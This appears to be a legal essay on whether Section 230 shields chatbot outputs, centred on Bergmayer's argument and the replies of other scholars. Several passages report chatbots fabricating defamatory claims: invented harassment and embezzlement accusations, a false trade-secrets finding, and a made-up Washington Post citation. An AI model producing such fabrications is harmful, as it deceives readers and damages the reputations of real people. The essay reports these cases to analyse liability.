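# John Bergmayer's argument that Section 230 does not shield generative AI outputs

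## Section 230 and Bergmayer's reading of it before chatbots

Section 230 (47 U.S.C. 230) is a 1996 US law that protects websites and other online services from liability for what other people post on them. John Bergmayer is legal director of Public Knowledge, a Washington nonprofit that promotes consumer rights, free expression and an open internet, and has long defended the law. Since 2023 he has argued that Section 230 does not cover the text a chatbot generates, because that text is the provider's own content, and that Congress should not extend the law to cover it. His argument rests on a reading of the statute that he had already set out by January 2023, in disputes over home rentals, online shopping and YouTube's recommendations.

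### The words of the statute

Congress wrote Section 230 largely to undo a 1995 New York court decision, Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy. Prodigy, an early online service, received more than 60,000 message board postings a day and deleted some of them as offensive. The court reasoned that deleting posts made Prodigy a publisher, much like a newspaper, and held it responsible for a libelous message it had failed to delete. Four years earlier, another court had found CompuServe, a competitor that did not review what it carried, not liable. Public Knowledge explained in a 2019 guide to the law that the two rulings gave online services a reason not to moderate at all.

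Section 230's central provision, subsection (c)(1), bars anyone from treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider." An interactive computer service is, roughly, any service that gives multiple users access to a computer server, including Facebook, Google and nearly every other website. Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online.

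The word "another" connects the two provisions by limiting the shield to information that comes from someone else. A service that is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing material is also a content provider, and the shield does not apply to that material. The same company can therefore be protected for one item on a page but not for the next. Public Knowledge's guide gives the example of the Wall Street Journal, which can be liable for an article on its site but not for readers' comments. The shield also has exceptions for whole areas of law, including federal criminal law and intellectual property.

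### Developing content and editing it

It is usually clear who created a post, but it is harder to say who is responsible for its "development", because a website nearly always does something to the material its users supply. Chief Judge Alex Kozinski (2008) gave the leading answer in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC*, an opinion for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

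Roommates.com matched people renting out spare rooms with people looking for one, and had about 150,000 active listings. Before anyone could search or post, the site required them to disclose their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and to state their preferences for a roommate on the same three points. The company wrote the questions and the menus of possible answers. It turned the answers into profile pages and used them to filter search results and email alerts, so that a subscriber with children would not be told about a room whose owner did not want children there. Two fair housing groups sued, arguing that the site was doing online what a housing broker cannot legally do offline.

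Kozinski held that the company had no protection for its own questions. Nor was it protected for the profile pages, even though users had picked the answers. He reasoned that a page can have more than one content provider, and that a company that requires an answer and writes the options helps develop the result, which made each profile a "collaborative effort." The filtering lost protection as well, because it used answers that the company had forced people to give. But the company had merely provided the site's open text box, where users described what they were looking for, so the court left that protected, as the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out.

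Kozinski observed that the broadest reading of "development" would cover the work of an ordinary search engine and leave nothing of the shield. The narrowest reading would cover only material that originated with the website, which would make the phrase "in part" redundant. He held that a site develops unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct." A number of courts have since adopted this material contribution test, and scholars now dispute how it applies to AI. Kozinski ruled only on whether the shield applied and left the trial court to decide whether the questions broke housing law.

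A service can also alter what a user wrote without becoming its author. In the Ninth Circuit case *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), Robert Smith had emailed a stolen-art website about paintings in Ellen Batzel's home. Ton Cremers, who ran the site, made minor changes to the wording and sent the message to his mailing list, and Batzel sued. The court held that publishers normally select and edit submissions, and that Section 230 covers this as long as the edited text keeps "its basic form and message." It said that development means "something more substantial than merely editing portions" of an email and selecting it for publication, in a passage reproduced by the case digest Internet Library.

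Public Knowledge wrote in 2019 that "editing is not authorship." Under this rule, a platform can correct a user's spelling, replace swear words with asterisks or delete a troublesome paragraph without losing Section 230 protection, but it is not protected if it adds a libel of its own. The rule also covers automatic edits. The Congressional Research Service cites a case in which Google's software had removed spaces and changed fonts in the text of its search results, and an appeals court found that these changes contributed nothing to the alleged defamation.

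### Recommending as publishing

Bergmayer applied these rules to algorithms in Gonzalez v. Google, the first case on the scope of Section 230 that the Supreme Court agreed to hear. After ISIS killed their 23-year-old daughter in a 2015 attack in Paris, the Gonzalez family sued Google, which owns YouTube, for aiding terrorism. They alleged that YouTube's algorithms had recommended ISIS videos to users and so helped the group recruit, according to the law firm Katten's *Section 230 Narrowing in the Future*. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of the suit under Section 230. Before the Supreme Court, the family argued that their suit concerned the recommendations, not the videos. The federal government supported them in part, arguing that a recommendation can carry a message from YouTube itself.

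Bergmayer, Petros and Feld (2023) supported Google in *Brief of Public Knowledge as Amicus Curiae in Support of Respondent*. Their first argument starts from defamation law, where publishing something only requires communicating it to at least one person other than the person defamed. They wrote that the family's own account of YouTube met that definition, since it said the company picked out users who were likely to want ISIS videos and showed them the videos, even if a recommendation reached only one person. Courts treat showing old material to a new audience as a fresh publication. A bare link is different because it only tells readers that something exists, whereas YouTube hosts the videos and lets viewers watch them on the spot.

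Bergmayer and colleagues also argued that courts look past the name of a claim and ask whether liability depends on the objectionable contents of someone else's material, as it did in this case. This argument does not depend on how YouTube displays anything. Bergmayer was blunter in a questionnaire about *Gonzalez v. Google* that Lennett (2023) published on Tech Policy Press. He wrote that calling the recommendation itself the wrong "seems disingenuous," since nobody would have a claim if the video were harmless. This is the stronger of the two arguments because it also covers recommendations that are not publications.

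The brief answers the government's point about a separate message by comparing YouTube with a newspaper. An editor who prints one letter out of many tells readers that it deserves attention, and a rule that protected the printing but penalized the implied endorsement would protect very little. But the brief says that if a service wrote its own descriptions for a list of "Recommended Videos of the Week", it would be liable for the descriptions, while the videos would remain other people's content.

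On this reading, using an algorithm does not affect a website's protection under Section 230. An algorithm is a sequence of steps, and "Display the most recent content first" is one. YouTube's algorithms are far more sophisticated, but Bergmayer and colleagues called them "different in degree, but not kind." If a website may have a section for the day's most important posts, they saw no basis in the statute for denying protection to one headed "Today's Most Important Posts, Selected for You."

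They treated search engines the same way. The family had tried to separate search results, which a user asks for, from recommendations, which arrive unrequested. The brief argues that a recommendation may be just a search result supplied in advance, and that publication in the common-law sense has never required a request. Search results also depend on more than the words a user types. Google and Bing adjust results to a user's location and search history, while DuckDuckGo advertises that it does not, and the brief treats such differences as the kind of competition Congress meant to encourage. A court that removed protection from recommendations would therefore have trouble keeping it for search.

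All of this concerns videos and web pages that other people made and that reach the viewer unchanged. Bergmayer and colleagues also argue in the brief, citing Batzel, that a provider that "so significantly transforms third-party content" as to change its fundamental character has created new content of its own. But Cremers had made only small changes, so the Ninth Circuit did not need to decide how to treat a thorough rewriting. Bergmayer and colleagues inferred the rule from the limit the court had stated. The inference is natural and fits the definition in (f)(3).

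### Publishing and business models

The second part of the brief asks the Court to clarify what Section 230 does not protect. Bergmayer had argued this at more length in "Section 230 Protects Speech, Not Business Models," an article in the *CPI Antitrust Chronicle*'s *Section 230* issue (2021). He thought scale justified the protection for hosting. A broadcast network airs 24 hours of material a day, much of it its own, and can reasonably be held responsible for all of it. By his figures, YouTube received about 720,000 hours of video a day, and liability for every minute might make such a service impossible. But he saw no reason for the law to favor an online business over a direct competitor that does the same thing offline.

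Bergmayer's clearest cases involved short-term rentals. San Francisco and Santa Monica prohibited platforms such as Airbnb and HomeAway from handling bookings for unregistered homes. The platforms argued that the rules would in practice affect which listings they took down, and that Section 230 does not let a city impose liability for publishing a listing. The courts rejected this argument because a platform could still publish any listing it received and was liable only for completing the transaction. Bergmayer likewise distinguished the listing, as speech, from the booking, as business conduct.

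Amazon's position is less clear when another merchant sells a defective product through its site. In Erie v. Amazon, a case about a headlamp, the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 did not block a product liability claim because the claim did not depend on anything Amazon had published. The claim still failed because Amazon was not the "seller" under Maryland law. In Oberdorf v. Amazon, the Third Circuit decided that Amazon was a seller under Pennsylvania law and let the main claim proceed. Oberdorf is weak support because the Third Circuit vacated that decision to rehear the case, as the 2023 brief notes in its citation, but Erie is enough for Bergmayer's argument. He concluded that a company that only hosts a listing is unlikely to count as a seller, and that one that does enough to count is being held liable for its own conduct.

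The 2023 brief extends the distinction to personal data. Using a detailed profile to choose a video for a user is publishing, but collecting the information for that profile is not, so Section 230 does not block privacy laws. It also does not protect a company that repackages other people's data into its own material, a point that matters for Bergmayer's later argument about chatbots.

Bergmayer's view of AI does not come from hostility to Section 230. He wanted Google to win the first Supreme Court case on the law's scope, and his organization, Public Knowledge, had called outright repeal a mistake in 2019. In Public Knowledge's statement announcing the brief, he said that YouTube was wrong to publish terrorist videos and that the spread of such material called for new policies, but that these "must come from Congress, not the courts."

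He kept to that division even where he would have preferred a different law. He told Lennett that making money from a video should perhaps bring greater liability, but that this would require changing the statute. He gave a similar answer about Zeran v. America Online, the 1997 decision that shaped how courts read Section 230. Zeran extended the shield to distributor liability, the traditional rule for bookstores, which are liable only if they know or have reason to know what they are selling. Bergmayer thought the reasoning was correct but, unlike many of the law's defenders, doubted that the opposite result would have imperiled the internet.

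### Gorsuch's remark and the Court's decision

The Court heard arguments in Gonzalez on February 21, 2023. In *Not, like, the nine greatest experts on the internet*, Howe reported that the justices seemed leery of a broad ruling. The title quotes Justice Elena Kagan's description of the Court. Kagan also asked whether such a large change should be left to Congress.

Justice Neil Gorsuch raised AI. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript, he began with subsection (f)(4), which lists the functions of the software providers that count as interactive computer services. One function is to "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content." Gorsuch asked Eric Schnapper, the family's lawyer, to assume that search engines do this and keep their protection, and that a company becomes a content provider only by doing more. He then said that artificial intelligence "generates poetry, it generates polemics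 today." He said this would be content that goes beyond picking and digesting, and "that is not protected."

The remark supports Bergmayer's position, but it is weak authority. Gorsuch was speaking for himself, and his question was whether the Ninth Circuit had been wrong to assume that "neutral tools," which handle all content by the same rules, never generate content of their own. He then asked Schnapper to assume that the remark was right. Schnapper replied that this was "not our theory," but went on to agree that software could create content outside the statute's protection.

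The Court never ruled on Section 230 in the Gonzalez case. At oral argument, Justice Amy Coney Barrett had asked whether it would need to reach Section 230 at all if Twitter won a case, due for argument the next day, that rested on the same theory of aiding terrorism. The justices took that course in May 2023, finding that the Gonzalez family could not establish liability even without Section 230. In a statement Public Knowledge published that day, Bergmayer said people often forget that the law is "only a liability shield." Without it, plaintiffs "still have to state a plausible legal claim," and these had not. He addressed the rest of his statement to Congress, where members had repeatedly proposed to withdraw the shield from platforms' moderation decisions. He said the First Amendment protects those decisions anyway, so people who sued over them would spend time and money in court and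 then lose.

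## Bergmayer's case that chatbot text is the provider's own content

Bergmayer turned to chatbots after the Gonzalez argument. In Public Knowledge's *Sorry Sydney*, he argued that Section 230 does not and should not protect companies from liability for what their large language models (LLMs) write. LLMs are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn to generate text by training on large amounts of it. The title refers to Sydney, the alter ego of Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

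Bergmayer started from the Gonzalez brief's reading that Section 230 protects a company only for publishing other people's material. On that reading, a chatbot company is protected only if the output is someone else's material.

### New text from old material

Bergmayer gave two reasons for treating the output as the company's own. The first is that LLMs "generate their own new content" after training on what other people wrote. He thought the output transformed the training material too thoroughly for the company to be fairly called a mere publisher of that material. He added that republishing other people's work does not take millions of dollars' worth of GPUs, the chips that run AI systems. Here he was applying the rule about transformed content that he and his colleagues had inferred from Batzel.

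Bergmayer's post happens to include an example, Bing's reply when he asked it to summarize the dangers of LLMs, including the claims people might bring against their makers. The reply lists social risks such as discrimination and leaks of private data, then possible lawsuits for negligence, strict liability, nuisance and defamation. Bing generated a new text from the three sources it cited, where a traditional search engine would have just listed them.

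Bergmayer also addressed the view that the original writers deserve some of the credit. At most, he argued, the people who wrote the training data, the company that made the LLM and perhaps the user are "all somehow co-creators" of the output. That would not help the company, because being responsible for content even "in part" is enough to lose Section 230's protection, as Roommates.com did over its profile pages.

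The fallback is easier to defend than the main argument because it does not require a court to decide how original a chatbot's sentences are. It still has to satisfy the material contribution test, which requires the company to have contributed to what makes the text unlawful. When a chatbot invents a false accusation, the company's own system has supplied the falsehood. The test is harder to apply when the accusation came from the user or from a web page.

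### Facts separated from their source

Bergmayer's other legal reason is that a service may not take "uprooted facts or data" from somewhere else and then escape liability by naming the source. Section 230, he wrote, is not an "I read it on the internet so don't blame me!" statute. He was replying to the defense that a chatbot only relays information other people put on the web. A company could argue this because Section 230 protects "information provided by another information content provider," and in ordinary English a fact is information.

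The argument comes from a passage about data brokers in the Gonzalez brief. Thomson Reuters sold what a court called "detailed cradle-to-grave dossiers" on millions of people, with names, photographs and other personal data, and claimed Section 230 protection when people sued. In Brooks v. Thomson Reuters (2021), a federal trial court in California ruled against the company, finding that it had created the dossiers, "albeit from third-party sources." Bergmayer and colleagues concluded that Section 230 covers "actual expressive material" from other people, such as a post or a video, but does not let a service repackage other people's data, facts and claims as its own expression. They also quoted Kozinski's warning in the Roommates.com case that protecting every website that uses third-party data would "eviscerate" the exception for developing content.

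Bergmayer illustrated this with a YouTube user, briefly in the amicus brief and at more length in *Sorry Sydney*. Suppose someone watches videos about vaccines or the QAnon conspiracy theory, then makes a video repeating a defamatory claim from them. Section 230 protects a "provider or user," so this person has the same protection as YouTube. Sharing the original video would be safe, just as retweeting was for the Twitter users in Banaian v. Bascom, a 2022 case that the brief cites. But the user is liable for repeating the claim in a new video, and cannot answer, "Not my fault, I learned it on YouTube!" If "information" covered the bare claim, that excuse would work, and anyone could safely repeat online a libel they had read there. Bergmayer applied the same rule to a company whose chatbot restates claims from its training data.

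The YouTube example covers a case that the argument about new text handles less well, in which a chatbot accurately restates an accusation from a real article. If the chatbot invents an accusation, the company has no earlier source to blame, but if it restates one accurately, the company can say that it added nothing false. On Bergmayer's reading, the company still has no immunity, because the maker of the video would have none either. The person in the example chose to believe and repeat the claim, while an LLM makes no such choice. That difference bears more on whether a plaintiff could prove defamation than on Section 230, whose definition depends only on who is responsible for creating or developing the information.

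Bergmayer accepted that Section 230 does not require a service to label third-party content in a specific way or present it "in full or verbatim" to keep its protection, which leaves room for the short excerpts in search results. But he gave no rule for distinguishing an excerpt from repackaged content. A chatbot that quotes two sentences from a web page, links to it and adds a sentence of its own would be a hard case under his argument. Brooks offers limited guidance because it is one trial court's decision about files that a company compiled for sale.

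### The user's prompt and the company's filters

In *Opening Remarks by John Bergmayer* (2023), given at the US Copyright Office that May, Bergmayer said that the users of AI tools, not the companies that build them, own any rights in the results, just as Adobe does not own the pictures people make in Photoshop. This is compatible with his argument that a chatbot's output is the company's own content, because copyright depends on who the author is, while Section 230 protection depends on whether the company is even partly responsible for the content. But the Photoshop comparison fits that argument poorly, since few people would blame Adobe for a libelous picture. If an LLM can be a tool like Photoshop, the company's responsibility should depend on how much the user contributed.

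Public Knowledge allowed for this in an early 2025 post proposing reforms to Section 230. The organization wrote that the law "does not apply to normal generative AI outputs," but left room for another answer where the user has explicitly asked for particular content. It did not define "normal." The exception would presumably cover a user who types out a false accusation and tells the chatbot to repeat it, but not one who asks who a person is and gets an accusation that the question never mentioned. Many requests fall in between, such as one for a cruel story about a named neighbor in which the user supplies the theme and the model the details. EFF's *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026) describes a similar range, from harmful content that the user generates to content that the company materially contributed to.

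The exception weakens the fallback argument from *Sorry Sydney*, in which the user's role made no difference as long as the company had a role too. By 2025 Public Knowledge accepted that a sufficiently specific prompt might change the answer, but did not explain how this fits with the words "in part." Public Knowledge's *A Policy Primer for Free Expression and Content Moderation, Part IV* is similarly cautious, saying that Section 230 "generally speaking, does not and should not protect generative AI."

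In the 2025 post, Public Knowledge added the argument that AI companies are "further shaping the content that users see" when they block or alter outputs, as they often do to stop users from breaking their rules. From this and the point about transformed training data, it concluded that a developer is at least partly responsible for the output.

The argument about filters is weak, and it conflicts with Public Knowledge's own account of why Congress undid the Prodigy ruling. If blocking some outputs made an AI company responsible for the rest, the company would be safer with no filter. This objection does not apply to a filter that rewrites an answer and introduces a false statement. Public Knowledge does not need the argument, since it holds that the company is already responsible for the text when the model generates it.

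### Tort law in the absence of a regulator

Bergmayer's case against a new liability shield for LLMs does not depend on how courts read Section 230. In *Sorry Sydney* he wrote that companies were rushing LLMs to market despite well-known risks. Without a broader set of rules for AI, he considered tort law, which lets people sue over harm done to them, "one of the only checks" on reckless behavior and dangerous products. A shield, he argued, would let the companies keep the benefits of a barely tested technology while everyone else bore the harm.

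Bergmayer treated ordinary liability as the default for any new technology, so anyone who wants an exemption has to justify it. He thought Section 230 was justified because it promotes free expression and allows valuable services that could not otherwise exist, but that nobody had made a comparable case for exempting LLMs.

Public Knowledge thought regulation was needed in addition to lawsuits. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, its policy counsel, Garcia (2023), asked for a federal AI regulator that could make and enforce rules, working alongside the agencies that already oversee fields such as housing and finance. Garcia also proposed dividing liability according to who caused the harm. A data supplier would be liable for inaccurate data, a developer for a flawed model, a deployer for using the model where it was unsuitable, and a user for illegal or unethical uses. He acknowledged that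 it can be hard to determine who introduced a problem.

The "provider's own content" is harder to identify when one company trains a model and another builds a chatbot on it. Both could be partly responsible for the output, and removing Section 230 protection would not settle which of them should pay.

Public Knowledge continued to cite the absence of a regulator in its argument. In 2025 it wrote that the courts would be "a necessary check" until a governance framework for AI existed, and pointed to a new administration that favored speed over safety. In 2026 it was still calling for a federal framework.

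### Perault's proposal and Bergmayer's reply

Matt Perault agreed with Bergmayer about the statute but not about what Congress should do. Perault, a former Facebook policy official, directed a technology policy center at the University of North Carolina in 2023 and now heads AI policy at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Lawfare published his *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* the day after the Gonzalez argument. Perault (2023) found it hard to imagine a court deciding that an LLM that drafts text does not develop it at least "in part." He contrasted this with Twitter, which does not draft its users' tweets. But he thought Section 230 might still apply where a company used an LLM only to rank search results or choose which passages to highlight.

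Perault expected liability to make companies cautious in ways that would hurt users. They might limit LLMs to vetted users, remove useful functions or withdraw from some states, and they would block lawful speech to avoid the risk of unlawful speech. Google and Microsoft could pay for the lawyers, but many startups could not, so the market would become more concentrated. He called the prospect "a massive chill on innovation," Oremus and Lima (2023) reported in the Washington Post article *AI chatbots may have a liability problem*.

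He considered three changes to the law:

- Congress could delete "in part" from the definition of an information content provider. This would protect companies when a user's prompt led to illegal content, but it would also widen the shield for every other platform.
- It could declare that an LLM is not a content provider when it answers a query. Perault thought this would give companies too little reason to prevent illegal outputs.
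- It could leave Section 230 alone and pass a separate law with narrow immunity that expired after two years. Companies would remain liable in some cases, such as active involvement in federal crimes, while researchers and government-funded audit committees studied what LLMs produced.

Perault preferred the temporary law, though he doubted that any of the three could pass.

Bergmayer recommended Perault's article, which said that companies would deploy LLMs only where they could bear the legal risk and that many people would welcome this. Bergmayer wrote that he was one of them. He accepted that large companies can bear litigation costs more easily than small ones. He wrote that a national restaurant chain can probably defend a food-poisoning suit more easily than a small restaurant can, but that the law should not respond "by making it easier for small businesses to poison people."

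The comparison works for customers who really were poisoned, but it does not address the cost of defending baseless claims, which was a large part of Perault's concern. Bergmayer had taken that cost seriously in the Gonzalez brief, where he and his colleagues warned that without Section 230 even a baseless suit over users' posts could bankrupt a small provider. He could answer that a small host cannot check thousands of strangers' posts, while an AI company designs and tests the system that generates its outputs. That is a good reason to hold the AI company to a higher standard, but the company would still have to pay to defend baseless suits.

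Public Knowledge addressed those bills in 2025, arguing that litigation costs alone were unlikely to decide whether an AI startup entered the market, since training data, energy and computing power already required massive investments. This is persuasive for companies that train large models, but less so for a small firm that builds a product on another company's model and never pays for the training. Oremus (2024) reported in *Google's AI answers could come back to bite it*, also for the Washington Post, that Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, said frivolous claims could "decimate" small AI firms and open-source developers.

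Bergmayer and Perault disagreed less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Both wanted to learn more about LLMs before settling the rules, but they differed on who should bear the cost in the meantime. Perault would have started with immunity and let it lapse, while Bergmayer would start with liability and reconsider if the benefits of LLMs became apparent and frivolous lawsuits seemed to be holding them back. Bergmayer described Perault's plan as an amendment to Section 230 and did not discuss the version closest to his own position, a two-year law.

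### AI search and the condition for revisiting liability

In *Sorry Sydney*, Bergmayer saw little benefit in LLMs. ChatGPT had once improved an awkward sentence for him, which he found "pretty cool, but mostly it seems like a fun toy." He had read about doctors using LLMs to appeal insurers' refusals, and he doubted that the new Bing improved on ordinary search. By the time he spoke to the Copyright Office that May, he had changed his mind about many AI tools after using them and seeing what artists made with them. In the same remarks, he worried about what AI would do to the open web by changing the economics of producing content and filling the web with low-quality automatic pages.

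He returned to this worry in May 2024, when Google began showing US users AI Overviews, generated answers that appear above the search results. Bergmayer told the Washington Post that such answers could ruin publishers that depend on search traffic and whose work AI needs for credible information. From that standpoint, he said, it might be "a really good outcome" if liability gave search engines a reason to keep sending people to other websites.

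Tort law would help publishers only indirectly. A newspaper that loses readers to an accurate AI answer has no false statement to sue over. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Oremus that Google becomes the source of the harmful information when its AI gets a summary wrong. But he added that courts have generally protected Google when it accurately summarized or quoted a website and linked to it. Such liability would reward accuracy and attribution, but a reader satisfied with the summary would still have no reason to follow the link.

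By 2026, most search engines showed AI answers by default, and Google handled about five trillion searches a year, TechSpot reported. At the request of the New York Times, the startup Oumi tested the accuracy of Google's AI answers on 4,326 searches. It found that 85 percent were accurate in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model, according to *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). Google objected that the test contained wrong answers and that Oumi had used one AI model to grade another. TechSpot estimated that Google gives more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour by applying the error rate to every Google search, so the estimate is too high if some searches produce no AI answer.

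A technology that answers everyday questions on this scale can no longer fairly be called a "fun toy." Use alone is imperfect evidence of benefit, because search users see the answers whether or not they asked for them, but answers that are correct nine times in ten are useful to many people. The first half of Bergmayer's condition now looks largely met.

The other half of the condition, that frivolous litigation is holding the benefits back, does not appear to be met in search. Google launched AI Overviews even though legal experts were saying Section 230 probably would not cover them. Perault had predicted narrow deployment, but he had also said the largest companies were best able to bear the risk, so Google's decision is weak evidence about startups that never launched. The risk of liability has not produced the outcome Bergmayer hoped for either, since search engines have kept expanding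 their AI answers while publishers complain of lost traffic.

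## Where other Section 230 scholars agree and disagree

Section 230 scholars mostly agree with Bergmayer about false accusations that a chatbot makes up, but they disagree about text that repeats an existing source or follows what the user typed. None of them was answering Bergmayer, and there appears to be no published reply that names *Sorry Sydney*. In 2023 they cited or disputed Perault's article instead.

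### The case for protecting chatbots

Jess Miers made the fullest case for protection in a March 2023 Techdirt article, *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She was then a lawyer at Chamber of Progress, an industry coalition whose partners include Google and Meta, and she now teaches law at the University of Akron. She argued that other people supply everything ChatGPT works with, because it generates nothing until a user types a prompt and its answer consists entirely of information that third parties put on the web.

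Miers relied on search engine cases. In O'Kroley v. Fastcase, the Sixth Circuit protected the text snippets in Google's search results because they came from the pages it had found. In Obado v. Magedson, a federal trial court in New Jersey extended the protection to autocomplete, the search terms an engine suggests as someone types. The court reasoned that a suggestion pairing a person's name with a damaging word shows only that other websites and users have made the connection. Miers thought ChatGPT did much the same thing when it predicted a plausible continuation of a text. She also compared its prompt box to the open text box on Roommates.com, which Kozinski had found protected.

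She added a practical worry that Bergmayer did not discuss. Because a chatbot responds to whatever people type, someone could bait it into an unlawful answer and then sue, which would make it a "perpetual litigation machine." The danger is smaller for defamation than for other claims, because a person who privately prompts a chatbot to libel him is the only one who sees the answer. It is greater if a friend does the prompting.

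Miers has since abandoned much of this position. In a comment under her article, she conceded that the argument about remixed content "isn't the strongest" and relied instead on the user's prompt. That December, in *Provider Liability for Generative AI Companies*, Miers and Philadelphia-Kossak (2023) wrote only that "perhaps" AI companies could rely on Section 230 where outputs derive entirely from what third parties supply. Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, quotes her as saying that chatbots generate speech reflecting their developers' editorial choices. She said this makes the companies "at least partial 'creators'" of the output, so Section 230 doesn't protect them. This is close to Bergmayer's fallback argument. Miers now wants a new immunity written for generative AI, so her disagreement with him has shifted from what the statute means to what Congress should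 do.

Others still read the statute as she once did. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) summarizes the work of the scholar Shaheen, who concludes that the law's wording shields generative AI because its outputs stem from users' prompts. But Shaheen considers that result harmful and would protect only companies that take steps to prevent harm.

### The case that the company writes the text

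The law professor Eugene Volokh argued against immunity in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*. He accepted that an LLM chooses each word by using patterns in other people's writing, but pointed out that human writers also depend on words they have read elsewhere. Section 230 lets Volokh repost someone else's libel on his blog without liability, but it does not protect him if he writes a new one, even by copying each word from a different web page, because he put the words together. In his view, an AI company is in the same position when its program assembles a false accusation from text that contained none.

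Volokh also argued that immunity would defeat the bargain behind Section 230. When someone posts a libel on a blogging service, the victim can at least sue the author, although the author may be hard to find or have no money. If a chatbot composes the libel and its maker is immune, the victim has no recourse "against anyone." Readers may also give the accusation whatever credibility they give the program, whereas they would recognize a blog post as one person's opinion. The lack of recourse is a strong reason to hold companies responsible for accusations their chatbots invent. That reason is weaker when a newspaper or a user made the accusation first, because the victim then has someone else to sue.

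The law's two authors, Democratic senator Ron Wyden and former Republican congressman Chris Cox, also think it does not cover chatbots. Wyden and Cox (2023) wrote in *The authors of Section 230* that the law does not protect anyone who creates content "even in part," and that applications such as ChatGPT create content "by definition." After ChatGPT falsely accused a law professor of sexually harassing a student and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist, Cox said Section 230 "clearly would not protect that," in Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots* (2023). Wyden told a Cato Institute conference in February 2026 that the law should not protect AI companies from claims about "the content they generate," according to SiliconANGLE's *Internet under fire* (2026).

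Cox and Wyden know the statute well, but courts give little weight to what lawmakers say about a law decades after it passed. Their argument that chatbots create content by definition is also too broad, since a chatbot can be set up only to quote.

### Answers that depend on how the system works

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where’s the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, argued that no single answer on Section 230 fits all generative AI. They thought a basic LLM, trained only to imitate existing text, was unlikely to be protected in many cases because it generates new content. In one example, an older version of ChatGPT reported that Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. The report was false, but Lemley had written academic articles about trade secrets, which may be why the model connected him with the offense.

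A system that can only quote is at the other extreme. Henderson and colleagues expected it to keep Section 230 protection in most cases because it resembles a search engine. But they described one that was asked what to do during a seizure and quoted a medical website's list of things not to do. Every word came from the website, but a court might hold the AI company responsible because the system's choice of passage reversed the meaning.

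Many AI search tools fall between these extremes. They use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds relevant documents and then writes an answer based on them. The answer can combine and paraphrase several sources, and it can include a claim that appears in none of them. Henderson and colleagues warned that a link to a real source may make such a claim more harmful, because the claim appears to have an authority behind it.

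Henderson and colleagues also found that the law could discourage safer training. If a company pays contractors to write model answers, it looks more like the author of what the chatbot later generates. If it relies on ratings from ordinary users, it has a better claim to protection, but users can manipulate the model. On a question Bergmayer left open, they thought a company that merely hosts another firm's model probably has immunity, while the firm that built the model may not.

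EFF looks at the output instead of the design. It thinks Section 230 protects a company whose tool "simply aggregates existing information," even if the result is defamatory, because someone else has already published it, but doesn't protect a company whose tool fabricates something harmful. Many outputs blend the user's input with the AI's, and EFF would leave those to the courts. It doubts that Congress could write a good rule before judges have decided some cases.

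EFF's test is easier to apply than one based on training methods, but EFF does not define "aggregates." Its reason for protecting aggregation is also too broad. In Bergmayer's example, a person who repeats a YouTube libel in a new video is liable even though the claim already existed online.

### Whether partial responsibility is enough

Bergmayer's fallback argument denies protection to any co-creator of the output, but courts usually ask more narrowly whether the defendant is responsible for the output's illegality. Miers cited Kimzey v. Yelp, in which the Ninth Circuit distinguished the steps needed to display unlawful content from "responsibility for what makes the displayed content illegal." Under that distinction, a company could be responsible for most of a paragraph but not for the libel in it.

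Bergmayer could reply, though he did not, that the statute covers both "creation" and "development," and that Kozinski devised the material contribution test to decide when a website develops content that its users supplied. A company whose system writes the sentence has created it, so a court might not need the test. Volokh gives this some support in a footnote, where he says that Kozinski's assurances of immunity concerned websites that republish what users submit, not those that create illegal content from material they find online.

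But Volokh does not go as far as Bergmayer. In another footnote, he says that a program may still be immune if it accurately restates or summarizes its training data, even in different words. He takes this from the law professor Derek Bambauer, who distinguishes generating new meaning from "merely repackag[ing] existing content." In the Gonzalez brief, Bergmayer and colleagues had argued the opposite, that a service loses protection when it repackages other people's claims as its own expression. Although both think chatbots can fall outside Section 230, they could disagree about whether it protects an accurate summary of a false article.

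The words "in part" are probably not enough alone, because a judge who follows Kozinski will want to know where the falsehood came from. This doesn't matter if the AI invented the accusation, but if it restated one, Bergmayer needs either the argument from "creation" or his separate rule about facts taken from their source.

Courts also won't always be able to answer quickly. In two cases about Meta's AI advertising tools, a California federal court treated whether the AI had contributed enough as a question of fact, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*. A company might therefore have to go through much of a lawsuit before learning whether Section 230 protects it.

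### Whether a prompt makes the user the author

In *Generative AI, Section 230 and Liability*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Miers and pressed her on this point. She answered that "the person who kicks off the query is the information content provider." She said that if somebody gets ChatGPT to explain how to make a bomb, the question is who caused the output, and that is always the user.

Miers treats causing a text as the same thing as creating it. An editor who asks a reporter for an article causes it to exist, but the reporter writes it. The comparison with Roommates.com has a similar weakness. People who used the site's open text box wrote the comments that other subscribers read, while a chatbot user writes the question but not the answer. Miers's argument also works only if the user is the sole content provider, and the company can be one as well.

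Miers and Philadelphia-Kossak discuss a dispute that shows the difficulty. The journalist Fred Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to a legal complaint and asked for a summary. ChatGPT could not open the link, but eventually produced a story in which the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Miers and Philadelphia-Kossak emphasize that ChatGPT had warned Riehl about its limits and that he kept coaxing it. Those facts may affect whether a reasonable person would have believed the story, but they do not make Riehl its author, since he had never suggested that Walters stole anything.

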